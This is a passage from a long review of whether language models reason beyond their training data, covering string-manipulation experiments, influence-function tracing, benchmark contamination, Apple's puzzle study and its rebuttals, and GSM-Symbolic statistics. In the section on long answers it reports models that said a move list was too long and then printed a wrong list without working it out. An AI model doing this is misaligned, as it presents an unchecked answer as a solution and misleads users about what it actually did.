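| 10% | 17.74% | 5.09% |
| 20% | 4.72% | 1.19% |
| 30% | 1.09% | 0.22% |

After the steep first drop, accuracy roughly halves with every five additional points of noise. This decline is gradual, but that doesn't help anyone who has to rely on the model.

Models also solved some problems on unseen chains when the researchers replaced rotation with reversal, which writes the string backwards. A model that had never reversed a string twice got 9.19% of those problems right. Some of these successes must be accidental, because a model that shifts when it should reverse still gets the right answer if two particular letters match, which happens in one string in 26, or 3.8%. Such matches explain less than half of the score, so the model may have applied a little of what it knew to the new chain.

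Calling a repair a "patch" is fair only if it doesn't generalize to other tasks. If examples of rotating twice also taught a model to shift twice, the model would have learned that operations can repeat, and each further repair would take fewer examples. If every chain needed its own examples, however many chains the model had already learned, the coverage thesis would be nearly true of that model.

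### Reasoning by degrees

Many opponents of the coverage thesis say the argument for it wrongly assumes that a model either has a general procedure or reproduces stored patterns. People, for example, catch balls by using simple habits of movement that work for almost any throw, without solving the equations of motion. A learner might begin by memorizing single cases, then find rough shortcuts that fail in unusual circumstances, and eventually find shortcuts that work very widely. Anyone who reasons with limited time and memory relies partly on learned patterns, so on this view it is more useful to ask how widely a model's patterns apply than whether it has any.

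Fodor (2025) argues the other side in *Line Goes Up?*, citing studies in which models had memorized single steps from their training data but combined several of them poorly. Fodor concludes that models learn superficial shortcuts instead of the structure of the problem. A critic who accepts that reasoning comes in degrees can still hold that these shortcuts are narrow, but must then estimate how narrow, and the estimate may change with each new model. The thesis that reasoning extends *only* as far as the training data then becomes hard to distinguish from the milder claim that performance declines beyond it.

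Opponents also ask three things of anyone who claims to have found a fundamental limit. First, the claim should rest on a theorem that applies to real models or on a strong trend across many tasks, because results on toy problems have often failed to carry over. Second, the claimant should explain why the limit doesn't prevent what models do well, such as writing working software, and why it should matter in future. Third, the claimant should give a reason to expect the limit to survive further progress and deliberate attempts to remove it.

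The coverage thesis meets the first demand moderately well. Its theorems don't establish a limit, but the failures on planning problems, puzzles and letter strings have enough in common to suggest a trend. Its answer to the second is that models do well where their training data are rich, but this is informative only if someone can measure how rich the data are without looking at the model's results.

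The third demand is the hardest to meet. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay on whether language models can reason generally, originally gave considerable weight to sceptical evidence. One of its main examples was GPT-4's poor performance on Blocks World with disguised names. A later note added that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better on both the ordinary and the disguised versions. Eighteen months after publication, the essay's author wrote that essentially all the specific evidence they had found most compelling had stopped holding for leading models within four months.

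Kambhampati's idea of an expanding inference horizon can fit this history, since developers kept training on longer and more varied problems. But it does so by letting the limit move whenever developers push it, which is much of what the soft-boundary view claims. The history doesn't prove that view either, because past failed predictions give us reason to distrust the next one but don't explain why the models improved. An optimist who expects the limit to keep moving also needs to explain why.

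### The comparison with people

Goedecke objects that Zhao and colleagues never compare their models with humans. People also rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and give up on hard problems, and experts who reason very well in their own field often do badly outside it. Goedecke thinks the "principled reasoner" against which Zhao and colleagues measure models doesn't exist. He suggests checking whether any paper that calls AI reasoning fake defines real reasoning precisely, or at least assesses human reasoning directly, and whether its tasks require a choice between approaches.

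*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* adds that people may misjudge what counts as general, because they seem to expect any intelligent being to manage tasks within human experience and to disregard tasks outside it. Noughts and crosses in seven dimensions has simple rules, yet hardly anyone could play it in their head without long training. The essay makes a similar point about the disguised Blocks World problems. Some versions had objects that "feast" on one another, and others used random strings of letters and digits that a human reader would have found nearly incomprehensible.

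Fodor replies that people and models fail for different reasons. A person who slips in a long calculation has usually forgotten something or stopped paying attention, whereas in Fodor's account a model goes wrong because it never learned how the problem works. Some evidence does point to a difference. Models trained on neuroscience articles with their characters reversed predicted the results of studies slightly better than models trained on normal text, so they can hardly have processed the articles the way a scientist does. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, human experts outscored non-experts by four to one on the hardest questions and by two to one on the easier ones, but language models scored about the same on both. These findings show that the models work differently from people, but not that they fail to generalize, because a method unlike ours can still work on new cases.

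Human failures weaken the argument for the coverage thesis, though they can't refute it. The critics argue that anyone with a general procedure would apply it to unfamiliar cases, so a model that doesn't must lack one. But people who have general procedures often fail to do this, so a model's failure is weaker evidence than the argument needs. The thesis could still be true because it is a claim about language models, whose successes might extend only as far as their data even if every person on earth failed at the Tower of Hanoi.

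A fair comparison would also have to give people and models the same information. Suppose a model has trained on shifting and then rotating strings made from the letters A to M, and must now do the same with NNNQ. It has seen A turn into N, but it has never seen what N turns into. A person would know from having learned the alphabet. To a model trained from scratch, the letters are 26 arbitrary symbols, so it couldn't work out the answer with certainty. The first step doesn't require that knowledge, because shifting moves letters in the same way whichever letters they are. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, the model got that step wrong too, writing AACE instead of NNQN. Most people would probably get it right even with unfamiliar symbols, so this comparison may well favour the critics.

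### Which problems lie outside the data?

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far test questions are from the training data of large commercial models, because the companies don't disclose the data. This makes the coverage thesis hard to refute. If a model solves a problem that looks new, even one that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, a defender of the thesis can say that its training must have covered the steps. If the model fails, the defender can say that its training didn't cover them.

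Changing the test questions doesn't entirely solve this. Fodor describes a science test, SciEval, on which GPT-4's accuracy in physics fell from 65% on published questions to 26% on newly generated ones, which looks like strong evidence of memorized answers. Fodor also warns that even new questions aren't enough, because a model may have learned their form and structure from earlier ones. The warning is reasonable, but someone could repeat it after any success. Fodor similarly argues that high scores on FrontierMath, a set of original and unpublished mathematics problems, might reflect "complex but superficial heuristics". No score would settle the matter unless one can say which heuristics are too superficial to count.

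The convex-region definition of extrapolation that Balestriero and colleagues use seems more objective because it is geometric, but it classifies almost every new case in high dimensions as extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains why this happens. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its boundary. Shortening each side of a hundred-dimensional cube by 2%, for example, leaves only 13% of its volume. New points therefore tend to fall a little outside the region that the old ones span, even when both come from the same distribution.

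This refutes only the version of the coverage thesis that equates coverage with the convex region, though some people take it to mean that neural networks extrapolate all the time and that the whole thesis is false. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when there are more dimensions than examples, almost every new point falls outside the region, which makes the test useless. If easy and hard cases both fall outside, the test can't explain why models solve some and not others. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that test images for standard classifiers also lay outside the region, but described the extent of extrapolation as "significant yet limited". How far outside a case falls, and in which direction, presumably matters more than whether it falls outside at all. That fits the soft-boundary view, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed far from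 the region.

### Tracing answers to documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which training documents a model depends on when it answers a question. The exact method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how its answer changes. Since nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, they estimated the effect with influence functions:

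I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

In this formula, θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its error in predicting document x, and f measures how improbable the model's own answer is under those weights. The last factor describes the direction in which the document pushes the weights during training. H measures how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights, so its inverse corrects for how firmly the rest of the data constrain them. The first factor translates the resulting change in the weights into a change in f. The document helped produce the answer if counting it more heavily in training lowers f.

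The researchers applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and to five million pieces of their pretraining text. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The researchers also searched the wider sample and found answers to some of the intermediate steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that had little influence.

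The influential documents for slope questions tended to explain or carry out the method, such as a piece of JavaScript that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Such documents appeared among the top hundred for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one question also tended to help with others of the same type that used different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models synthesized procedures from many documents and that developers probably don't need to cover every case in the training data.

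This counts against the crudest form of the coverage thesis, in which a model retrieves near copies of worked answers, but not against a subtler form, because the procedures were in the training data. The researchers also acknowledge gaps in their evidence. They examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so the most influential documents might be rare ones they never saw. If so, the models would depend on a few specific texts, which is the opposite conclusion. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant and partly because superficially similar questions that required no reasoning mostly showed no such pattern. They also left out fine-tuning, and neither model had the long reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models.

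### Searching open training data

More recent work starts with the test problems and searches a model's training data for matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates. These are training examples that are worded differently from a test problem but would teach a model everything it needs to solve it. A program first converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picked out the closest matches. A language model then judged whether these were duplicates.

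The search covered all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the pretraining text. It still found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter for removing test questions from training data caught more than 6.5% of them. The judge missed some duplicates that the researchers identified by hand, so the true figures are probably higher. But the definition of a duplicate is broad. It includes training problems that are more general than the test problem, and MBPP's exercises are so common, such as flattening a nested list, that duplicates were bound to exist.

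Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much such duplicates help. They took half the problems in a test, wrote new versions of them, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on these and tested it on both halves. They also tried a different test of a related kind. The results for one way of writing the new versions in each case were:

| Test | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
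| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on problems for which it had seen no duplicate. Training on texts that were only similar in topic had almost no effect. In another experiment, the researchers mixed in duplicates at a rate they considered realistic, four per test problem in every 10,000 training examples. Scores on the other half of MuSR were 10 to 11 points higher than those of models trained without duplicates.

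The researchers call this shallow generalization, because the gains extended to new problems in the same test but mostly not to other tests. The models plainly learned more than the examples they saw, which we wouldn't expect on a strict retrieval account, but what they learned on MuSR didn't seem to help much on other tests. The evidence for this limited transfer is weak. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the test related to MuSR, so an improvement there might not have shown, and the test paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. The gains on Python did carry over to its related test, which was a good match. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that part of the progress on such tests is shallow, but explicitly reject the reading that it is illusory.

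Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data. Models would therefore do better on covered problems even if coverage made no difference, so a correlation between coverage and accuracy doesn't by itself show that coverage helps.

### Predictions that could fail

To test the coverage thesis, its proponents would need a complete record of the training data, including the problems used in reinforcement learning. Before seeing the results, they would also have to commit to a rule for deciding which test problems those data cover. The definition by Chang and colleagues depends only on the data, which shows that such a rule is possible for simple tasks. For realistic tasks, someone has to decide in advance how finely to divide a solution into steps.

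Defenders of the thesis would also have to decide how to count the model's own attempts. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a solution that no person wrote and then trains on it. If that solution counts as training data as soon as the model finds it, nothing the model solves during training can fall outside its coverage, and the thesis is true by definition. Counting only the problems and texts that the developers supplied makes the thesis testable.

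The most direct experiment would train two models on the same data, except that the second model's data would omit every problem of a certain kind. In the baker's case, the second model would see plenty of multiplication and division but never a problem that required both. Researchers would then ask both models to share the rolls among fourteen shops, along with several hundred similar questions. They would also test both on problems of equal length that the omission should not affect, to check that the models are otherwise equally capable. If the second model did about as well as the first on the combined problems, it would not have needed examples of that combination in training. If it failed almost completely, the recombination claim would gain strong support, at least for models of that size and training.

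Proponents of the soft-boundary view should make predictions too, because "performance weakens gradually" fits almost any decline. They could state in advance how much accuracy a model will lose with each additional unfamiliar step and how many new examples will restore it. If a model trained on thousands of operations collapsed at the first unfamiliar step, that would be strong evidence against their view, especially if training on new examples improved accuracy only on the cases most similar to them.

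## What failures on longer puzzles show

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Marcus welcomed as support for the coverage thesis. They made four puzzles steadily larger until the models stopped solving them, and concluded that reasoning models had not developed a general ability to solve problems. Other researchers replied that the models had failed because of mundane obstacles, such as the length of the answers, and that some of the puzzles had no solution.

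### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles because they suspected that training data contained problems from the standard mathematics tests. Models scored lower on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 exam, although human contestants did better in 2025. Researchers can also change a puzzle's size while keeping its rules the same, and check every move with a simulator.

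In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into a single gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The fourth puzzle is Blocks World, which Kambhampati's group had used earlier.

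| Puzzle | Moves needed for size N | Where models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | About 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly in proportion to N | By 30 blocks |

The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them the same total number of tokens.

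As the puzzles got longer, the models' reasoning traces grew at first, then shortened near the point where accuracy collapsed, although most were still far below the output limit. The shortening was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far these models can scale their reasoning.

They also added a solution algorithm to the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. This looks like the most damaging result, because following a method should be easier than discovering one. But Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the Tower of Hanoi method is so well known that a reminder could hardly help. The Checkers Jumping algorithm tried moves one by one and backtracked from dead ends. A model following it still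 has to search for the solution, so that test doesn't show whether it can carry out prescribed steps.

### Answers too long to write out

The most popular reply to Apple, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began as a joke. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and, The Decoder reported, later told readers that the comment was never a genuine rebuttal and was full of errors. For example, an early version assumed that models write out the entire list of moves again at every step, which would exhaust the 64,000-token output limit at six or seven discs, close to where the models failed. In practice they write the list once, so at about ten tokens per move, the solution fits within the limit up to twelve discs (40,950 tokens) and exceeds it at thirteen (81,910). In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before this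 limit.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus grants that some answers were too long for the models, but points out that eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than twelve discs from their paper, but this does not affect the collapse at eight discs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, directly tested whether output length explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, and began each new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

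A model may also decline to write a long list that would fit. When Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disc puzzle, it calculated that the solution takes 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and looked for a shortcut. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with nine or more discs. The model wrote that the answer would be too long, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without having worked through it. The Decoder quotes Chan as calling such behaviour "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models".

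This convincingly explains why traces shorten on large towers, and it makes the drop in effort look much less like a fundamental limit. It explains the results on the other puzzles less well. Goedecke added a note to his essay acknowledging that the best objection to it was that models failed those puzzles when there were far fewer moves to write.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models therefore had the method in some usable form. Marcus replies that a model can retrieve such a program without understanding the puzzle, and counts the result as a success for combining neural networks with symbolic code. The programs are weak evidence for or against the coverage thesis, because models should write such widely published code well if the thesis is true.

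### A boat for three

River Crossing can be solved with a three-person boat for up to five pairs, but not for six or more. Shojaee and colleagues originally tested larger groups, and they write in the main text of their paper that the boat holds three people in every puzzle with more than three pairs. If they used that boat, they marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution. But the appendix to an early version mentioned the three-person boat only for puzzles of up to five pairs, which suggests that they may have used a bigger boat for six or more. In their reply to critics, they write that a four-person boat changes the nature of the puzzle, and they now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They don't state which boat they used in the original runs.

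A boat for four does change the puzzle. Two complete pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and the group can repeat this until everyone is over. No actor ever leaves their agent, so nobody can break the rule. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved such puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle that takes far fewer crossings but whose solution is hard to find. The length of an answer seems to matter little when each step repeats a simple routine. Success with 100 pairs is poor evidence of planning for the same reason.

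The dispute about the boat doesn't affect Apple's result for three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in eleven crossings with a two-person boat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move at about the fourth crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person-boat puzzles under nearly the same prompts, so even in 2025 not all reasoning models failed this way.

### When small errors add up

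A model that knows the method and makes occasional slips will still fail most long puzzles, because one wrong move spoils the answer. If it gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all L moves right is

P = p^L

A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle needs 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move solves it about 36% of the time. With fifteen discs, the puzzle needs 32,767 moves, and even a model with 99.99% accuracy per move solves it only about 4% of the time.

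| Accuracy per move | 7 discs (127 moves) | 8 discs (255) | 10 discs (1,023) | 15 discs (32,767) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% | Practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 88% | 77% | 36% | Practically 0% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 4% |

If a model has the same small chance of error on every move, each extra disc roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle, because the number of moves about doubles. A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse on a plot of accuracy against the number of discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles and none with nine. Squaring 18.2% gives about 3%, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts, so a score of zero is unsurprising even if the error rate stayed the same.

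Compounding error also explains a finding that Shojaee and colleagues use against their critics. With ten discs, models typically made their first mistake within about the first 100 moves, long before they could have run out of space. This is good evidence against the output limit as the cause, but compounding error would produce such early mistakes, since a model with 99% accuracy per move makes its first error at move 100 on average. A reminder of the algorithm also wouldn't help a model that has trouble carrying it out.

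Shojaee and colleagues argue that random token choice can't be the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. It even did slightly worse, failing every eight-disc puzzle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can be wrong about some moves without any randomness in its output. At temperature zero it will make the same mistake on nearly every attempt, so 25 attempts provide little more evidence than one.

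Other Apple results don't fit a constant error rate per move. According to Marcus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a little under 80% of seven-disc puzzles and hardly any with eight. Eight discs take about twice as many moves, so a constant rate would predict a little under 64%. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve discs, though it had got past move 100 with ten. A constant rate doesn't explain why mistakes would come earlier on taller towers, but a model that stopped working through the moves and guessed would make such mistakes. An error rate of one in a thousand moves would let a model solve an eleven-move River Crossing puzzle 99% of the time, so models that failed it must have been choosing wrong crossings far more often than that.

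The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed this in *LEAD* with the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. They put an efficient strategy in the prompt, so the models only had to apply it. In one condition, they asked for a single move at a time and showed the model only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step, for towers of up to twelve discs.

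Errors of this kind are easy to correct by voting. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting on each move therefore raises the chance of completing a ten-disc tower from about one in 29,000 to 74%. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues (2025) with using this method to make a breakthrough on the Tower of Hanoi, in a paper on solving a million-step task without an error.

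Voting failed on Checkers Jumping because the errors were concentrated on a few moves. The models were almost never wrong on most moves, but with twelve or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got certain moves wrong more than half the time, as did GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, with fifteen. More votes can't help when most of them are for the wrong answer. Usually the model had chosen the right move but miscopied the board, leaving out one red checker from a long run of reds or adding a blue one to a run of blues. The difficult moves also largely differed between models.

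The models fail on longer puzzles because they lose count when copying many identical symbols, a known weakness of this kind of network, and not because they don't know the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might solve this problem. A sceptic can fairly reply that someone with a general procedure for copying would not need the numbers. Still, if numbering might be enough, these failures are weak evidence of a limit on reasoning.

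### Newer models

Pushkin and Abbé handled the difficult moves by having the model predict eight moves ahead from several recent positions and combining the predictions by vote. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle they tried with thirteen to sixteen checkers of each colour, and 80% of those with seventeen, which take 323 moves. The models Apple tested had failed at 24 moves. GPT-5.2 had the advantage of an efficient strategy and software to collect the votes, but it was running at a low reasoning setting.

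Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further, telling Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong, that they came from a quirk in the training of models now obsolete, and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". The article gives no data for this and doesn't identify the quirk. A trained tendency to avoid writing out long sequences would fit the shortened traces, but it wouldn't explain an illegal fourth move in River Crossing. Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. The checkers results don't test his claim about newer models, because GPT-5.2 came before them.

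Tests of long computer tasks give some indirect, mixed evidence. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026) tests models on tasks that take many steps and are carried out through text commands. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed only 7 of the 46 tasks, and the best model, Grok 4.5, completed 13. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026), which uses a different set of 77 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 and GPT-6 Astra completed more. The researchers describe long execution as a central bottleneck even for these models.

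Models from GPT-5.5 onward therefore still have trouble with long tasks. But a model can fail such a task because it misjudged what to do, misread an error message or ran out of time, and these differ from the fault that Apple reported. To test Bubeck's statement, researchers would need to give the original puzzles to the models he named, without tools, and publish every answer. A clear result would show whether the fault Apple reported is gone, but it would not explain why.

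### The same puzzle under another name

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus again blames unfamiliar data, but the experiments on size can't establish this because nobody knows which sizes were in the models' training data. Shojaee and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair River Crossing, which takes eleven. They suggest the reason is that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because River Crossing requires searching among possible crossings, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, and because solutions for three pairs are easy to find online.

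Examples of the actors-and-agents puzzle are easy to find under other names, however. Logicians have long called it the jealous husbands problem, and a close relative is known as missionaries and cannibals. Chan, though a critic of Apple's paper, noticed that models seemed to do much better on the three-pair version when the prompt used one of these names instead of actors and agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sometimes even gave the correct answer after a reasoning trace that had not reached it, which suggested to Chan that they had memorized a solution.

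This is the sceptics' best evidence. The puzzle takes the same number of crossings under either name, so neither output limits nor compounding error can explain the difference. The difference resembles the drop in GPT-4's performance on Blocks World when names were disguised, but it appears in models trained to reason. A correct answer after a failed trace is also better explained by retrieval than by reasoning in the trace.

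The observation is still informal, with no published counts of successes and failures. Part of the improvement may come from understanding the rules instead of recalling the answer. Shojaee and colleagues print a trace in which Claude misreads the rule about actors and agents with only two pairs, and a familiar name could prevent that mistake. The missionaries puzzle is also slightly easier, because only the number of people from each group on a bank matters, not who belongs with whom. A fair test would use the jealous husbands puzzle, whose rules match exactly, and state the rules in full each time.

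### Separating length from unfamiliarity

Larger puzzles are usually both longer and less familiar, so Apple's results have many possible explanations. An experiment could vary length and familiarity separately by giving models a well-known puzzle and a disguised copy with the same structure, each at several lengths. Researchers would explain the rules and an efficient method in every prompt, use only solvable puzzles, and count refusals separately from wrong moves.

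Researchers could also have a model solve only the end of a large puzzle. The last 31 moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi transfer the five smallest discs onto the five largest, which are already in place. The ordinary five-disc puzzle also takes 31 moves, so a model that solves it but fails from this position is having trouble with the extra discs or the unfamiliar starting point. In a further condition, software could keep track of the discs for the model. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) built an interface for this purpose in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*.

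Before testing whole puzzles, the researchers would measure the model's accuracy on single moves from every position on the way to the solution. Multiplying these accuracies gives the expected success rate if errors merely accumulate. If length alone causes the failures, the model should do equally well on the familiar and disguised versions, and its success rate on both should be close to that prediction. If unfamiliarity causes them, the model should do worse on the disguised version even when it takes only a few moves.

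To test Kambhampati's idea of an inference horizon, researchers need to control what the model has practised. They could train two copies of an open model on the disguised puzzle, one on solutions of up to 63 moves and the other on solutions of up to 255, with the same total number of moves in each training set. They would then test both copies at 127 and 511 moves. The coverage thesis predicts that the first copy will collapse at 127 while the second succeeds, and that the second will collapse at 511, each falling well below the success rate that its single-move accuracy implies. If both copies instead stay close to those rates, even beyond the lengths they practised, accumulated slips explain the collapse on longer puzzles.

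## What sensitivity to numbers and wording shows

Results on the River Crossing puzzle under its other names suggest that a model's success can depend on familiar wording. Researchers have tested for the same effect on a larger scale by changing the names, numbers and irrelevant details in school arithmetic problems without changing the logic. Critics expect a model that knew the procedure to do just as well after such changes, but harder numbers, ambiguous wording and chance can also lower its score.

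### School problems with blanks

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, another paper from Apple, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and turned each into a template. A template has blanks for the names and numbers, a list of what may fill each blank, and conditions that keep the answer a whole number. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one about a cook who first peels some food and then sautés it in batches. The answer is always total ÷ (pieces peeled per minute) + total ÷ (batch size) × (minutes per batch). Two of the versions it allows are:

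| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and food | Sophia, shrimps | Sarah, clams |
| Peeled per minute | 6 | 14 |
| Batch | 30 in 10 minutes | 35 in 17 minutes |
| Total | 90 | 140 |
| Answer | 15 + 30 = 45 minutes | 10 + 68 = 78 minutes |

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each question, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. They also made harder problems by adding clauses that require more work, and others by adding a clause that has no bearing on the answer. These are some of the average scores:

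| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 tests differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was more than one standard deviation from the average on the new ones, usually above it. The researchers suspected that some original questions had leaked into the training data. They also proposed that the models were imitating reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning logically, a claim close to the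 coverage thesis.

The scores with two more clauses don't help test this, because those problems really are harder. The other columns give more direct evidence.

### How much variation chance produces

A model that gets 90% of such questions right won't score exactly 90 on every test of 100. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a test score and the model's true accuracy, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points.

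If a model has 90% accuracy, about 95% of its scores on 100-question tests will fall between 84 and 96, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be 13 or 14 points apart. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points and the typical gap is 18. The gaps that Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking are therefore no larger than chance would produce.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in detail in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). In their analysis, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant change between the original and the new questions, three did worse and one did better. Two of those four results also look doubtful. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b the same scores on the new questions, to the decimal, as their instruction-tuned versions, though the scores on the original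 questions differ.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that an ideal reasoner would solve either every version of a question or none, so its score wouldn't vary. Gemma2-9B's 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, between the ideal reasoner's zero and the 4.1 expected if the model had the same chance of success on every question. A model that solved 86 of the templates nine times in ten, and the other 14 one time in ten, would have nearly the same average and spread as Gemma2-9B. Gemma2-9B was therefore fairly consistent on each question but did slip when the numbers changed. Occasional mistakes in a sound method would produce these results, and so would a learned pattern that fits most versions.

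A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If a model's accuracy truly fell from 90% to 85%, a test with only 100 original questions would often miss it. Ivanova and colleagues tested seven largely unrelated models as a group and found weak evidence that models do worse on the new questions (p = 0.047 with the largest model of each family, 0.078 with the smallest).

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and used a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. They found a significant change in 8 of the 20, not including Gemma-7b. Chance would produce about one such result in 20 tests at the usual threshold, so some of the models almost certainly are sensitive to the changes.

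### Larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues found that one of Apple's templates couldn't generate the question it came from, because the original has 62 toys and the template's range starts at 100. They measured how well Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of various sizes and estimated that it would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers nearer the original. That 4.5-point difference comes from arithmetic alone. The model's whole drop on GSM-Symbolic was 5.9 points, but the estimate covers only one of the hundred templates.

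Długosz and colleagues checked the whole set and found that its numbers do tend to be larger than those in the original questions. They measured the load of digits in a problem by

γ = Σ log₁₀(n), taken over the whole numbers n that appear as digits in the text.

γ is 5.2 for Sophia's shrimps and 6.1 for Sarah's clams. When the researchers adjusted for this load, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Large numbers also stopped mattering when the models wrote a short program and had a computer do the calculation.

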